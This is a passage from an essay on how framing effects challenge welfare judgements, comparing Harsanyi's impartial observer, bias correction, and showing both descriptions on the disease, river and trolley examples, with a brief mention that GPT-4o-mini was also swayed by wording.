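Two years later, Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion without the imaginary lottery. His aggregation theorem assumes that everyone affected by the policies, and whoever evaluates them, has preferences about risky prospects that satisfy expected utility theory. It also assumes that the evaluator is indifferent between two policies whenever everyone affected is. The evaluator must then rank policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities, Σ aᵢUᵢ(x). The theorem doesn't make the weights equal. An evaluator who counted Anna ten times as heavily as Ben could satisfy every assumption, so anonymity has to be added as a further requirement, as does a common scale for comparing people's utilities.

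In the disease problem, suppose nobody knows which 200 people the certain programme would save. Each person then has a one-third chance of surviving under that programme and a one-third chance under the gamble. If people care only about whether they themselves live, both programmes give everyone

1/3 × U(live) + 2/3 × U(die).

The observer is therefore indifferent between the two programmes. Being cautious gives the observer no reason to prefer either one, because each person faces the same two outcomes with the same probabilities under both. The observer would choose the certain programme if 201 people were sure to survive under it, and the gamble if only 199 were.

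This is a reason to question the caution that Thoma defends, at least when the risks fall on other people. The Cookie Monster gives up only his own cookies by being cautious. But an official who prefers 173 certain survivors to the gamble lowers everyone's chance of survival from 33.3 to 28.8 percent, and all 600 people could object to that.

Gibbard (1982), in *The Prospective Pareto Principle and Equity of Access to Health Care*, examines the principle behind this objection, that a policy is better if it improves somebody's prospects and worsens nobody's. The principle sounds hard to reject, since it applies only when people's prospects don't conflict. Yet Gibbard argues that it has far-reaching consequences for health policy. For example, it supports withholding the most effective treatment for a grave illness if that treatment is expensive enough.

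The tie depends on what people care about. If they also want their neighbours to live, surviving is better under the gamble, because all 600 survive together, but dying is worse, because nobody is left. Which option is better then depends on how strongly people feel about each of these outcomes.

It may also matter whether officials already know who the 200 are. If they do, the certain programme guarantees that those 200 survive and gives the other 400 no chance. The total is unchanged, so the observer is still indifferent. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that such sums leave out the fairness of giving everyone a chance. On that view, the gamble is better when the names are known, but choosing the 200 by lottery would remove its advantage.

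Another problem is that adding up people's utility curves would mix their attitudes to risk with how well off they are. As Thoma points out, the Cookie Monster's utility curve bends because he is cautious, even though he values every cookie equally. This makes no difference when everyone either lives or dies, but it could when a policy leaves people with different degrees of disability.

### What the observer leaves out

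The observer doesn't need a reference point to decide about the river. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 160 people in danger faces a 62.5 percent risk of drowning if the engineers leave the river alone and a 37.5 percent risk if they divert it, so the observer chooses to divert it. By the same reasoning, the observer would replace the stroke unit with the screening programme, and would keep the screening programme if it already existed.

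But the impartial observer also favours driving over the person trapped on the road to save five others, because that lowers a random person's risk of death from five in six to one in six. If Foot's usual verdict is right, the observer misses the difference between harming people and failing to help them.

The observer ignores entitlements in much the same way. Suppose Anna has $15, Ben has $5, and an extra dollar is worth more to whoever has less. The observer moves $5 from Anna to Ben. That seems right if Anna stole the money from him, but the observer would do the same if she had earned it.

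A defender of Harsanyi can reply that people would live in fear if officials could sacrifice anyone for a larger group, and that nobody would work if others could take their earnings. The defender can add that the observer should count these effects when comparing general policies. This reply justifies many ordinary rights, but only by their consequences. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the person on the road has a claim not to be killed even if nobody else hears about it.

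### Showing both descriptions

We could show a real person both descriptions and ask for one judgement, instead of imagining an observer. This assumes that someone who sees both descriptions will judge better than someone who sees only one. The method works well when one option is plainly better, as it was when Tversky and Kahneman combined the payments from two gambles. In the disease problem, though, seeing both wordings reveals a conflict but doesn't resolve it.

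DeKay's complete descriptions come close to this remedy. Most people who read them chose the certain programme under both wordings, so they leaned towards caution where Harsanyi's observer would be indifferent. But the wording still influenced them somewhat, as it did GPT-4o-mini even when the model was given both numbers. Each of DeKay's versions kept its own verb, and a display with both verbs would still have to put one first.

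A designer could always use the same display, as Zhang and colleagues did when they standardised probabilities. *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, by Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, goes further by defining a "transparent" frame for gambles and choices over time, proving that it is unique and giving algorithms for constructing it. An experiment confirmed most of the paper's predictions about how choices under risk shift between presentations. A unique format leaves designers less room to steer people, but people may still read it with a preference for caution or for the present policy.

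Bernheim and Rangel have a more basic doubt about letting people settle conflicts between their own choices. Choosing between one's earlier choices is just another choice, made in another frame. If we add it to the record and keep the earlier ones, their criterion can't rank any more options than before. If we replace the earlier choices with it, we need a reason to trust it more, and asking the person to choose again would only raise the same question about the newest choice.

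The disease problem has at least a partial answer. A judgement made with both descriptions in view deserves more trust because each original wording left out half of the outcome. This argument is close to Bernheim and Rangel's reason for disregarding choices based on a misunderstanding, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer one complete display to another.

Showing a judge both wordings also doesn't make the judge impartial. Someone who lives in the second town can read both descriptions of the flood carefully and still vote against diverting the river out of self-interest. A judge with no stake may also refuse, because of a principle against killing or a habit of leaving things alone. The reversal test could help to distinguish these motives in a way that showing both wordings can't.

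### Consistency and impartiality

The table shows how the four procedures handle the disease problem, and whether they guarantee description invariance and anonymity.

| Procedure | Disease problem | Description invariance | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only preferences that hold in every frame | No ranking | Yes, for the options it ranks | No |
| Remove the estimated biases | Still reverses | Only with a fixed reference point or a straight value curve | No |
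| Imagine an equal chance of being anyone | Tie, if people care only about their own survival | Yes | Yes |
| Show both descriptions | Most people choose the certain programme | Only if the display never varies | No |

Three of the procedures start from what the decider wants, so they preserve any favouritism the decider shows under every wording. Harsanyi's observer secures both properties only because Harsanyi assumed the observer had an equal chance of being each person. An agent could combine that assumption with a fixed display, but it would still need a rule for ties that doesn't depend on the wording, such as tossing a coin.

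An agent can accept anonymity without accepting the rest of Harsanyi's view. A rule against killing people who would otherwise be safe can also be anonymous, because it can protect whoever is in that position. Under this rule, the engineers should leave the river alone, whichever town each person lived in. But to apply the rule, the agent needs a baseline to determine who would otherwise be safe.
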